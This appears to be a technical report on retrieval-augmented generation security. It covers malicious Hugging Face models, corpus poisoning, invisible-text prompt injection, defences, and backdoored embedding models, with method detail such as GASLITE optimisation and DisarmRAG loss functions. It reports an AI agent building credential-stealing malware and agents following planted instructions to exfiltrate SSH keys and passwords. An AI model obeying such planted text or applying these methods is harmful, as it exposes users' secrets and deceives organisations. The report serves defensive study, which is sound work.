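On 24 November an AI agent uploaded malware disguised as a version of the language model Llama 3.2. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts the findings of JFrog, a security company that traced the malware to ARTEX, a hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Loading the model with `trust_remote_code=True` ran code that collected passwords and access keys from the machine and posted them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The agent had also put this code in two pickle files, which PyTorch 2.6 and later would block by default.

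Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights and therefore no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of real victims. Both models were disguised as language models, but the method would work at least as well with an embedding model, since many people are used to turning on `trust_remote_code` for those.

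### How common malicious models are

On 26 November Düzgün's project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, or about 1.5 per million. The five had 2,428 downloads in total, and all contained GGUF files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, so the rate among those is about 22 per million.

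None of the five was an embedding model, and none ran code just by being loaded. Two had a Windows program hidden after the last tensor and a chat template that made the model start every reply with a command to unpack it. The user had to copy and run the command. The other three used a template to add hidden instructions for AI agents that had permission to run commands. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. Neither method would work with an embedding model, because it returns a vector instead of a reply.

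The number of victims also can't be read from the 2,428 downloads, because one person can download a file several times. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) also points out that the first two models contained the hidden program but lacked the command until 26 November. Anyone who had downloaded them earlier would have had a dormant copy.

However, a scan on a single day misses whatever the hub has already removed. The fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer reported had over 80 times as many downloads as the five models combined, but it had been removed months before the scan. Hugging Face had disabled the ARTEX agent's repositories two days before the scan. The scan also left out Spaces, the part of the hub that hosts apps. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 pages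 there promoting fake game cheats, at least one of which led to malware.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files still available that day from Ollama, another source of downloadable models. The file's digital fingerprint matched the one Düzgün had published.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI, a security company that works with Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. That is up to 1.3% of models, thousands of times Düzgün's rate. Protect AI's count includes suspicious files that may not be attacks, while Düzgün counted only models with an identified malicious purpose and looked mainly for poisoned templates and hidden programs. The true rate of malicious models probably lies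 between the two, but neither figure is the chance that a particular organisation will download one, because people don't choose models at random.

### Loading a model safely

The simplest protection is to choose an embedding model that is available in safetensors format and works with `trust_remote_code` off. If only a pickle version exists, someone can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine and give the rest of the organisation the converted file. Conversion removes the pickle instructions but preserves any harmful behaviour stored in the weights.

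If a model needs its own code, ThreatRoundup advises reading the Python files and specifying the exact version to load, so that later changes by the publisher have no effect. Some embedding models keep their code in a separate repository, and for these, specifying the model's version is not enough. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for the version of the code.

Since a library's check can fail, the environment that loads the model should contain little worth stealing. The ARTEX agent's malware looked for access keys in the settings of the machine that loaded it. It would have found almost nothing in a container or virtual machine without cloud keys, passwords or access to other internal systems. An embedding server is fairly easy to isolate because it only has to receive text and return vectors, and it can run without an internet connection once the model is in place.

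Blocking the connection only during loading is not enough, because custom code can run every time the model embeds something and could read every chunk and send it out later. Allowing connections only to Hugging Face would not have stopped the ARTEX agent's malware, which posted its stolen data there. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads. A stricter option is to download models on a separate machine and copy them to the embedding server. Even then, malicious code on that server could return false vectors.

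Finally, the libraries need updates. These are the main versions to check.

| Library | Flaw | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-transformers | Pickle files loaded without `weights_only` | Before 3.1.0 | 3.1.0 |
| sentence-transformers | Check skipped for local folders | Up to 5.5.1 | Included in the code after 5.5.1 |
| PyTorch | Code could run despite `weights_only` | Up to 2.5.1 | 2.6 |
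| Transformers | Configuration could trigger a code download | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | 5.3.0 |
| Transformers | Code saved before consent | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | None listed on 1 September 2026 |
| Diffusers | Check separate from code loading | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |

Updates can take a long time to reach users. Nearly three months after Hugging Face fixed the configuration flaw in Transformers, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of the library's weekly downloads, according to Pluto Security. Hugging Face had mentioned the fix only briefly in its release notes, so many users may not have known they needed it. Container images also keep the same library versions until someone rebuilds them, so organisations should check those too.

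## Hostile documents and input sanitisation, 2023 to 2026

A safely loaded embedding model still embeds whatever documents it receives, including ones written to deceive. Many organisations trust their document store because they filled it themselves. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes this trust as the general assumption in RAG deployments. It gives examples of where the assumption fails, such as Wikipedia pages, company wikis and material imported from other firms, which the store's owner chooses but other people write.

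In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described how instructions inside a retrieved page or email could take over the application that reads it, according to *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026). *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) recounts how, the same year, Zhong and colleagues added crafted passages to search collections and got embedding models to retrieve them for a wide range of questions.

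### Getting a false passage retrieved and believed

Corpus poisoning works only if the planted text is retrieved and changes the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) uses a separate part of the text for each. To change the answer, the attacker has a language model write a short, fluent passage that supports a false claim. To get the passage retrieved, an attacker without the embedding model's weights puts the target question at the start, which pulls the passage's vector towards the question's. An attacker with the weights can also search for words that bring the two vectors closer.

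In the simpler version, planting five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 passages led the system to give the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. These experiments usually retrieve five passages, so if all the planted texts rank at the top, the language model receives only passages that agree with one another.

An attacker who can plant only one passage has to overcome the genuine passages retrieved with it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that does this by presenting the correct answer as out of date. The simplest version works only for one question and close paraphrases of it, so a second version uses a language model to write false background information that also affects related questions.

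The early success rates may be somewhat too high. *PoisonedRAG* counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may mention a false answer only to reject it.

Many early experiments also stored each planted text whole, whereas real systems cut documents into chunks. A cut can separate the false claim from the words meant to get it retrieved. *Confundo* (2026) gives this as one reason earlier attacks do worse in practice, and trains a model to write hostile text that still works after being cut into chunks.

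### Passages optimised for a known embedding model

Copying the question into the passage works only if the attacker can guess roughly how people will phrase it. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, targets a whole subject instead. The attacker collects or invents sample questions q₁ to qₙ, embeds them with the model E and averages their vectors:

t = (E(q₁) + … + E(qₙ)) / n

The attacker then looks for a passage p whose vector is as similar as possible to t. This is close to embedding inversion, since both look for a text that produces a given vector, but here the text must also contain the attacker's message.

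The handbook example shows why the average is a good target. The question "How long is parental leave?" had the vector (1, 2, 2). Suppose "Can fathers take parental leave?" has the vector (2, 1, 2). Their average points in the same direction as (3, 3, 4), and a planted passage with that vector has a cosine similarity of 0.972 to both questions. The genuine chunk, (2, 3, 6), scores 0.952 and 0.905, so the planted passage outranks it for both questions.

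To find such a passage, GASLITE keeps the message fixed and adds 100 arbitrary tokens after it. It uses the model's weights to estimate which replacement tokens would bring the passage's vector closer to t, tests the most promising ones and keeps the best. After 100 rounds, the added tokens usually read as nonsense, but the passage's vector is close to t.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine embedding models on a collection of 8.8 million passages. When they targeted a single known question, the planted passage always ranked first on all nine models. To target a whole subject, such as Harry Potter, they built ten passages from half of the available questions and tested them on the other half. On six of the nine models, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for more than half of the test questions, on average. Targeting all subjects at once was much harder. Even with 100 passages, the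 attack reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of questions on most models.

Vulnerability to poisoning depends heavily on the embedding model. On Contriever, which many poisoning studies use, a single malicious passage reached the top ten for every question about a subject, so results from Contriever alone can exaggerate the danger. Models that rank by dot product were generally more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, because an attacker can raise a dot product by making the vector longer. Among the cosine models, those that give even unrelated texts fairly similar vectors appeared easier to attack.

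GASLITE also worked in an ordinary chat application. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI with its default settings and inserted ten passages built earlier from other people's search questions. OpenWebUI then split the books into chunks, often mixing planted and genuine text. A planted passage still reached the top three for 13 of 20 new questions, and 7 of the answers turned negative about Harry Potter. Without the optimised tokens, the same hostile message reached the top three only once and changed no answers.

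GASLITE needs the embedding model's weights, which are public for many popular models. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, showed that an attacker does not need them. They started with a passage of instructions to the language model that had nothing to do with the user's question. On its own, this passage never reached the top five results in any of 11 collections. They then sampled thousands of ten-token openings, embedded each one together with the instructions, and used the best to guide the next round of sampling. With an opening of ten tokens or fewer, the passage reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. The search took up to 150,000 requests to the embedding service and cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

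Newer and larger embedding models offered no clear protection. Chang and colleagues attacked eight models on a collection of financial questions and succeeded at least 90% of the time on each. But in the collection of 8.8 million web passages, the attack tended to fail on questions that several genuine passages already matched very closely.

An attacker also benefits from knowing which embedding model the victim uses. Openings built for one small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although those built for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Keeping the choice of model secret may therefore slow an attacker down, but the attacker has only a few popular models to guess from.

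### How often the language model believes the passage

The early papers on these attacks assumed that a language model would usually rely on the text it retrieved. Dai and colleagues tested this assumption by running GASLITE, PoisonedRAG and two simpler attacks against prompts with instructions that developers commonly use, such as telling the model to check the passages for false information or to use its knowledge of the real world. They report that such instructions cut the attacks' average success rate from 82.3% to 22.3%.

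Their detailed results show a slightly smaller drop. The 82.3% is the average for GASLITE and two versions of PoisonedRAG across five language models. The averages in the detailed results for the same attacks and models are as follows.

| Added instructions | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Keep the answer short | 82.3% |
| None | 60.9% |
| Keep the answer short, check the passages and use real-world knowledge | 35.2% |
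| Check the passages and use real-world knowledge | 26.1% |

Removing the request for a short answer accounted for about 21 points of the drop, before any instruction to check was added. A model that can write at length has room to identify and explain a contradiction. With no length limit, either of the two checking instructions alone lowered the average to 37% or 38%.

The five models were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Qwen2.5-Max and QwQ, released between July 2024 and March 2025. All were well behind the best models by December 2026. GPT-4o mini, the oldest, was also the easiest to fool. In a later test with stronger defensive prompts, PoisonedRAG and GASLITE succeeded 16% to 22% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, compared with 39% to 48% against GPT-4o mini. Newer models may be better at spotting false passages, but two models from one company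 are weak evidence of this.

The questions probably matter more than the models' age. Dai and colleagues used public collections of general-knowledge questions, so the models had often learned the right answers in training. A language model has not learned how much parental leave a particular employer offers. If a planted page says two weeks and the genuine page says twenty, the model can detect the conflict but can't resolve it from its training. If only the planted page reaches the top five, the model may not detect a problem at all. Instructing the model to rely on real-world knowledge can also backfire, because organisations often use RAG to supply newer information than the model learned in training.

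Dai and colleagues' own attack gets around the checks by also altering the embedding model. Planted documents alone can still do harm when they contain instructions instead of false facts. *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a November 2026 study of language models that write industrial compliance documents, placed instructions inside the source documents. The instructions worked in 57.0% of trials, and instructions to falsify content worked best.

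A hostile document can do more than cause a wrong answer if the system can also take actions. Chang and colleagues planted one email in a mailbox and asked a group of AI agents an ordinary question about its contents. In about 80% of trials, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, followed the email's instructions and sent out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

### Text that people cannot see

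A person who reviews a document before uploading it will probably notice a paragraph of instructions to an AI system. Attackers can avoid detection by making the text invisible. The program that extracts text from a file (a parser, or data loader) often still extracts the hidden text.

This happens because a file stores characters separately from their appearance. A PDF page is a series of drawing commands that specify characters and their size, colour and position. A simple parser collects the characters and ignores the rest, so white text on a white background comes out the same as black text. Word files can mark text as hidden, and web pages can use style rules to move text off the screen. Web pages also contain image descriptions and screen-reader labels that most visitors never see. Metadata fields, such as a document's title and keywords, can also carry hidden text if the parser adds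 them to its output.

Other tricks alter the characters in visible text. Attackers can insert zero-width characters, which take up no space, replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same, add accents, or use control characters that change the order in which text appears. A reader may see a normal sentence about parental leave while the embedding model receives a string of broken words. The resulting vector may be so far from the vector of any question about parental leave that the system never retrieves the passage. Attackers can therefore use these tricks to suppress genuine information as well as to disguise false information.

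Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, tested 19 attack techniques on five popular data loaders, using Word, HTML and PDF files. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. This figure measures how often the attacks worked when the loaders read the files, not how often users would have received a wrong answer. The team also reports high success rates against six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

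Pajola's published code, the *PhantomText Toolkit*, can make text transparent or shrink it to zero size. Its functions for hiding text in metadata, outside the page or by matching its colour to the background are still unfinished. The toolkit also includes a scanner for defenders, but its listed detections cover only unusual characters, not invisible text.

Willison describes a 2025 demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page of programming advice. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's files and sent them to an outside website. Antigravity fetched the page from the web rather than from a vector database, but a RAG system that stored the page could retrieve the same instructions.

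### Controlling sources and parsing files safely

Input sanitisation works best as a series of checks, starting with who supplied the document. An organisation can limit who may upload files, require a login and record where each file came from. Guo and Wei recommend a conservative policy on which web sources a system may use. These measures establish who sent a document, but a trusted employee can still upload a supplier's PDF without knowing what is hidden in it. Some collections, such as mailboxes, can't restrict their authors at all, because anyone who knows the email address can add a message.

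Parsers need protection from the files they open, because a malicious file can attack the parser before the embedding model receives any text. Apache Tika, a widely used program for extracting text from documents, had a serious flaw of this kind, which its maintainers disclosed in December 2025 as CVE-2025-66516. A PDF containing a specially made form could exploit the way Tika processed XML, allowing an attacker to read files on the server or send requests to internal systems.

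The maintainers had published a notice in August 2025, but they attributed the flaw to Tika's PDF module. The faulty code was in the core library, so anyone who had updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable. An organisation that accepts CVs or invoices as PDFs could have received a malicious one from a stranger through its upload form.

Isolation protects a parser just as it protects an embedding server. The parser should be able to read only the file it is processing and write only the extracted text. Limits on memory and processing time also stop a single file from blocking the queue.

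### Comparing the text with the page and cleaning characters

To find hidden text, software can turn each page into an image, read the image with optical character recognition (OCR) and compare the result with the parser's output. If the parser finds three paragraphs that OCR doesn't, someone should look at the page. The comparison catches transparent, tiny and off-page text without a separate rule for each technique. It can also expose lookalike letters, since OCR will usually read a Cyrillic letter in an English word as the Latin letter it resembles.

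The comparison will raise false alarms because OCR misreads tables, formulas and poor scans. Guo and Wei warn that OCR errors can also create other problems. Deleting all invisible text is risky too, because many scanned PDFs consist of an image with an invisible text layer that makes the document searchable. Removing that layer would remove the entire document from the RAG system.

Guo and Wei tested two simpler methods. Their sanitiser removed hidden parts of web pages, and their normalisation step replaced unusual characters with standard ones and deleted zero-width characters. They built a collection of 6,200 pages resembling social media posts and planted instructions in different places. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a language model obeyed those instructions.

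| Where the instructions were | No defence | Sanitising | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sections of the page | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Text with zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 |

Each method worked mainly on the tricks it was designed for, so a system that accepts web pages needs both. Neither did much against labels for screen readers, perhaps because sanitisers tend to keep accessibility features. A third measure required the language model to support every sentence of its answer with a citation. With all three in place, the average fell to 4.7%, but cleaning documents doesn't account for this result alone, because the citation rule applies when the model writes the answer.

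Sanitising increased response time by only about 3%, and sanitising and normalisation together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points. The defences remained fairly effective on 2,350 real web pages when Guo and Wei adapted the planted instructions to get past them. The attack success rate rose from 12.0% to 15.8% with sanitising alone, and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all three measures.

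Character cleaning has to suit the language of the documents. Persian and several Indian languages use some zero-width characters to display words correctly, so deleting them everywhere damages genuine text. NFKC, the standard form of normalisation that Guo and Wei used, doesn't turn Cyrillic letters into Latin ones. Finding Cyrillic letters that pass for Latin ones requires a separate list of lookalikes or a rule that flags words mixing two alphabets.

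Cleaning also can't remove visible instructions. These made up 49% of the attacks that succeeded despite Guo and Wei's defences.

### Detecting instructions

A classifier can check each chunk before embedding and flag text that appears to give instructions to an AI system. This is difficult mainly because ordinary documents also contain many instructions, such as a line in an employee handbook about ignoring an earlier version of a policy, or the steps for running commands in a software manual. A classifier strict enough to catch hostile instructions phrased as company policy would also flag many of these harmless passages.

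Classifiers can also reliably detect some disguises but almost always miss others. *Hiding in Plain Floats* (2026) tested four ways of hiding hostile content, using GPT-5.4, Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A group of classifiers reduced the success rate of three of them to zero, so a product evaluation limited to those three would have given the classifiers a perfect score. The fourth succeeded 94.3% of the time with the classifiers and 94.0% without any defence. By stricter definitions of success, it still worked in 29% to 82% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal.

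Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) inserted unrelated content into passages and found that both classifiers and carefully prompted language models often missed it, especially when the passages varied in subject and style. A judge model also has to read the hostile text, which may contain instructions aimed at the judge.

### Filtering by perplexity

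Optimised passages often read as nonsense, and a defender can measure this with perplexity. A language model goes through the text and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 35, the perplexity would be 35. Higher values mean the text was harder for the model to predict.

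Dai and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 35 for normal text and 2,818 for GASLITE passages. They then tested a filter with a threshold based on ordinary instructions. In the test, the attacker had planted false passages and an instruction telling the language model to trust them. The instruction was unrelated to the user's question, so it needed optimised tokens to be retrieved. HotFlip, an older method, swaps a few tokens in the instruction.

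| Method | Perplexity of the instruction | Instruction retrieved, without → with filter | Attack success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 163 | 34% → 7% | 54% → 41% |
| GASLITE | 2,818 | 100% → 0% | 83% → 35% |

The filter caught every GASLITE instruction, but the attack still succeeded 35% of the time because the false passages stayed in the store. In this test, the filter checked only the instructions. Fluent false passages would probably have passed even if it had checked them.

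A long chunk can also hide a burst of nonsense. Suppose a chunk contains 100 tokens with a perplexity of 2,818 and 300 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 35. Because the perplexity formula averages logarithms, the whole chunk has a perplexity of only about exp((3 × ln 35 + ln 2,818) / 4) ≈ 105. Lists of part numbers or computer code could easily score higher. Checking short stretches of text separately makes the burst easier to find.

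Attackers who expect a perplexity filter can adapt their passages to evade it. Ben-Tov and Sharif set their filter's threshold just high enough to let every genuine passage through, and it still caught the original GASLITE passages. They then tested three variants of the attack. One accepted less similarity to the questions in return for lower perplexity, another considered only tokens to which a language model assigned high probability, and the third added 10 tokens instead of 100. All three kept most of their success after filtering.

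PoisonedRAG's false passages need no such changes, since a language model wrote them and they read like normal text. A well-written false statement about parental leave has no higher perplexity than a true one, so *PoisonedRAG* found perplexity filtering insufficient. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, however, reports that a simple perplexity filter reaches an AUC of 0.9 or more against existing attacks. This means that in at least nine out of ten pairs of one hostile and one genuine passage, the hostile one has the higher perplexity. The two results may differ because some attacks produce nonsense and others produce fluent text.

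Even an AUC of 0.9 can be too low for a large store. If a filter wrongly flags one genuine passage in a thousand, it flags about 8,800 in a collection of 8.8 million, and ten planted passages would be hard to find among them. The same error rate is harmless for the handbook, where it would produce less than one false alarm in three hundred chunks.

### Other statistical filters

Other filters look for signs that remain in fluent text. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) is based on the observation that planted passages densely repeat the words of the target question, while genuine passages cover a wider context. This approach suits attacks such as PoisonedRAG, which copy the question into the text. However, legitimate FAQ pages also repeat questions, and an attacker can paraphrase the target question.

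A defender can also look for groups of similar passages, since an attacker who plants five texts for one question may produce five near copies. TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages and removes suspicious ones before the language model answers. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against it 18% of the time. A single planted document forms no group, and attackers who plant several can vary the wording. *CleanBase* (2026), which presents a detector for hostile documents, made its tests harder by using several templates so that the planted documents would be less alike.

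For embedding models that rank by dot product, an unusually long vector is a useful sign of a hostile passage. GASLITE passages had much longer vectors than genuine ones, and a filter that removed anything longer than the longest genuine vector caught them. When Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted the attack to keep its vectors short, it reached the top ten for only 9.6% of questions on a version of Contriever, where the unfiltered attack had almost always succeeded. This loss was much larger than the fluent versions suffered, because the attack had depended on long vectors. The filter doesn't help with models that scale every vector to length 1, but attackers can't exploit length in those models either.

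### Quarantine and logging

New documents can wait in a separate store until the checks are finished. During that time, the operator can also test their effect on retrieval, rather than their wording, by embedding a few hundred typical questions and counting how often each new chunk reaches the top five. A page about parking that ranks highly for questions about parental leave, pensions and sick pay is worth reviewing. The test suits passages like GASLITE's, which aim at many questions at once, but it would probably miss a passage aimed at a single question that isn't on the list.

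A person should review the flagged documents with the extracted text next to the original page, because a reviewer who opens only the PDF will miss any invisible text. False alarms can also weaken security, since staff may start approving documents without reading them if too many genuine ones are quarantined.

Some hostile documents will pass the checks, and good records limit the damage. For each chunk, the system should keep the name of the person or website that supplied it, the date, the original file and the results of the checks. It should also record which chunks it used for each answer. If someone finds a planted page about parental leave, the operator can delete its text and vectors, look for other documents from the same source and contact the employees who received false answers based on it. These records contain employees' questions and pieces of internal documents, so they need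 the same access controls as the store.

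## Embedding models altered by an attacker, 2024 to 2026

Anyone can download an open embedding model, change its weights so that it fails only on certain questions, and publish the result as an improved version. The altered model can still be in safetensors format, need no code of its own and score well on public benchmarks. The format and the lack of custom code show that the file won't run an attacker's program, and the scores show that the model usually finds the right passages, but none of these checks shows how it handles a question that an attacker chose in advance.

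### What a backdoor changes

A backdoor in an embedding model changes the vectors of a few chosen texts and leaves almost all others unchanged. For example, an attacker may want a question about parental leave to return the handbook's page about parking. The original model embeds the question as (1, 2, 2) and the altered model embeds it as (2, −1, 2), while the vectors of the handbook's chunks stay the same.

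| Chunk | Similarity in the original model | Similarity in the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Parental leave | 0.952 | 0.619 |
| Sick pay | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Parking | 0.190 | 0.905 |

The parking page moves from last place to first, although the handbook has not changed. The question "Where can I park?" has the vector (6, −2, 3) in both models and still retrieves the parking page, with a similarity of 0.980. A tester who never asks about parental leave would not notice the change.

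The attacker can make the backdoor activate on one question, on any question about a topic, or on any question that contains a trigger (a particular word or other feature).

### From image models to retrieval

BadEncoder, a 2021 attack on image models, showed that a backdoor in an encoder carries over to classifiers that others build on it. Researchers applied the idea to text retrieval in 2024. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) uses grammatical errors as the trigger, so users can set it off by accident. *TrojanRAG* (2024) links triggers to misleading passages planted in the document store. In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Clop and Teglia made every question about a chosen topic retrieve a single document containing instructions to the language model.

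These attacks train the model on poisoned examples, and this training can also shift the vectors of unrelated texts. Dai and colleagues reproduced TrojanRAG and measured recall, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top 100 results. Recall fell by 7.0 points on MS MARCO and by 7.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles. It rose by 2.3 points on Natural Questions, which had supplied the training data, so a developer who tested only on that benchmark would have seen the backdoored model outperform the original.

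### How DisarmRAG alters the model

DisarmRAG, which Dai and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in November 2026, is designed to avoid such side effects. It responds to the finding that language models often reject false passages when told to check them. The attacker plants several false passages and an unrelated instruction telling the language model to trust them. A normal embedding model would rank the instruction far down, but the altered model puts it in the top five.

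The attacker needs full control of the embedding model's weights before the victim downloads it, and a way to get documents into the victim's store. The attacker doesn't need to see the language model, its system instructions or the rest of the store.

In the parking example, the question moved towards the passage, whereas DisarmRAG moves the planted instruction towards the question. If the instruction starts at (2, −2, 1), its similarity to the parental leave question is 0. The altered model might move it to (4, 7, 4), which raises the similarity to 0.963 and ranks it ahead of the genuine chunk. The question has to stay in place because it must still retrieve the false passages, and because moving it could disturb similar questions. Moving the instruction does not disturb genuine documents, since none of them uses that text.

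The training objective has one part for each of these aims. It uses the target question q, the planted instruction i, a similar but harmless instruction i′ and another question q′. Let E(a) be the vector of text a, and let s(a, b) = exp(E(a)·E(b) / τ), where τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The contrastive part is

L₁ = −ln[s(q, i) / (s(q, i) + s(q, i′))] − ln[s(i, q) / (s(i, q) + s(i, q′))]

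Training minimises L₁. The first fraction approaches 1 when the question is much closer to the planted instruction than to the harmless one. The second approaches 1 when the planted instruction is much closer to the target question than to the other question. Without the second fraction, the instruction might be retrieved for many questions and attract attention.

The other part keeps the questions still. Writing E* for vectors after the change,

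L₂ = (1 − E(q)·E*(q)) + (1 − E(q′)·E*(q′))

For vectors of length 1, each bracket is zero if the question's vector hasn't moved and grows as the vector moves away from its original position. The full objective is L₁ + λL₂, where λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the question vectors in place.

### Why the change is hard to notice

DisarmRAG also limits how it changes the weights. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of W independently, but DisarmRAG adds a low-rank matrix UVᵀ, where U and V have only r columns each. This changes the layer's output by U(Vᵀx), so the edit hardly affects an input when the r numbers in Vᵀx are all close to zero. For a 768 by 768 matrix and an r of 4, the attacker sets 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824.

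But the low rank doesn't explain the whole effect. Dai and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives on ordinary questions. The table gives the change in recall in percentage points.

| Method | FEVER | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisarmRAG | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| The same, without L₂ | −59.1 | −67.2 | −63.9 |
| Direct fine-tuning | −77.1 | −73.5 | −69.5 |

Without the part that holds questions in place, the low-rank edit did almost as much damage as direct fine-tuning. None of these comparisons adds L₂ to direct fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the low rank contributes by itself.

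A second attack supports the same conclusion. In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed 1.58% of the weights of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a recent open model. They then made a small correction that brought the results for other questions closer to the original model's. On Natural Questions, the first edit changed the average number of correct passages in the top five by 0.075 for untargeted questions, and the correction reduced this change to 0.002. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method whose changes are also low-rank, changed the average by 0.063. An attacker who explicitly protects ordinary questions can therefore do much less visible damage than one who relies on the edit being low-rank.

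### What DisarmRAG achieved

DisarmRAG succeeded on 94% of targeted questions from Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini as the language model, compared with 48% for the best attack that only planted passages. The language model had instructions to check its sources, and an attack counted as a success only if the response gave the attacker's answer and left out the correct one. Success with the same embedding model ranged from 69% to 95% across six language models and three collections.

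The 94% comes from 100 questions, but Dai and colleagues made a separate edit to the embedding model for each one. Their results on Natural Questions show that a published model targeting many questions at once is less effective and easier to notice.

| Questions targeted by one model | Attack success | Change in recall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | −1.1 |
| 5 | 90% | −1.4 |
| 10 | 84% | −1.4 |
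| 20 | 82% | −3.4 |
| 25 | 78% | −3.6 |

The paper summarises the effect of a single edit as a difference of less than 1% on BEIR, a group of public retrieval benchmarks. Most of its measurements fit that summary, but three ranking scores on FEVER, a fact-checking collection, fell by 1.5 to 2 points. Editing GTE, a different embedding model, lowered recall on Natural Questions by 3.5 points. These drops would not necessarily worry a user, since harmless versions of a model also differ by a few points.

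Dai and colleagues then tried defences that work while the system answers questions. The table gives the attack's success on Natural Questions with each defence.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Perplexity filter | 94% |
| Filter on the share of content words | 94% |
| Vector search combined with keyword search | 90% |
| Filter combining several measures of unusual text | 89% |
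| Self-RAG, which has the model critique its passages and answer | 87% |
| Rewording the user's question | 83% |
| InstructRAG, which has the model explain how passages support its answer | 79% |
| TrustRAG, after the attacker adapted | 75% |

The text filters failed because the planted instruction is ordinary prose, with a perplexity of 36, almost the same as that of normal text. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time on all four language models tested when the system told them to treat passages as reference material and ignore any instructions in them. Newer models may resist better.

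TrustRAG's grouping of similar passages worked much better against the original attack than the table suggests, holding the average success rate to 22% across three collections. The rate rose to 72% only after Dai and colleagues rewrote the planted instruction to get past TrustRAG. A real attacker might not know which defences a victim uses, so the 22% is also relevant.

The paper discusses rerankers but does not fully test one. A trusted reranker might move the planted instruction back down the rankings. But Dai and colleagues found that a similar edit to a reranker could raise the instruction's score from 0.000 to 0.999. To exploit this, an attacker would have to get the victim to install two altered models.

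### Getting the passages into the store

DisarmRAG works only if the victim's store contains both the false passages and the instruction. The attacker therefore has to predict an important question, persuade an organisation to install the altered model, and get documents past that organisation's checks. The last step may be the hardest when the source is a handbook that only the personnel department can edit, but it is much easier when the system takes in web pages or email.

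This requirement also gives the defender a second chance to stop the attack. Limiting who can upload documents works no matter how badly the model has been altered. The ingestion program might also break the link by accident if it stores the instruction in the same chunk as neighbouring text, because that would change the chunk's vector.

Liu and colleagues found that altering the embedding model makes planted passages much more dangerous. For each of 100 questions, they planted five false passages in a collection of 8.8 million web passages. On average, the original Qwen3 model retrieved 1.87 of the five, and the altered model retrieved 4.84. With Mistral-7B, a 2023 language model asked to answer concisely, the share of answers containing the attacker's claim rose from 47% to 93%. Altering the model for 100 questions took about 36 minutes on one graphics card.

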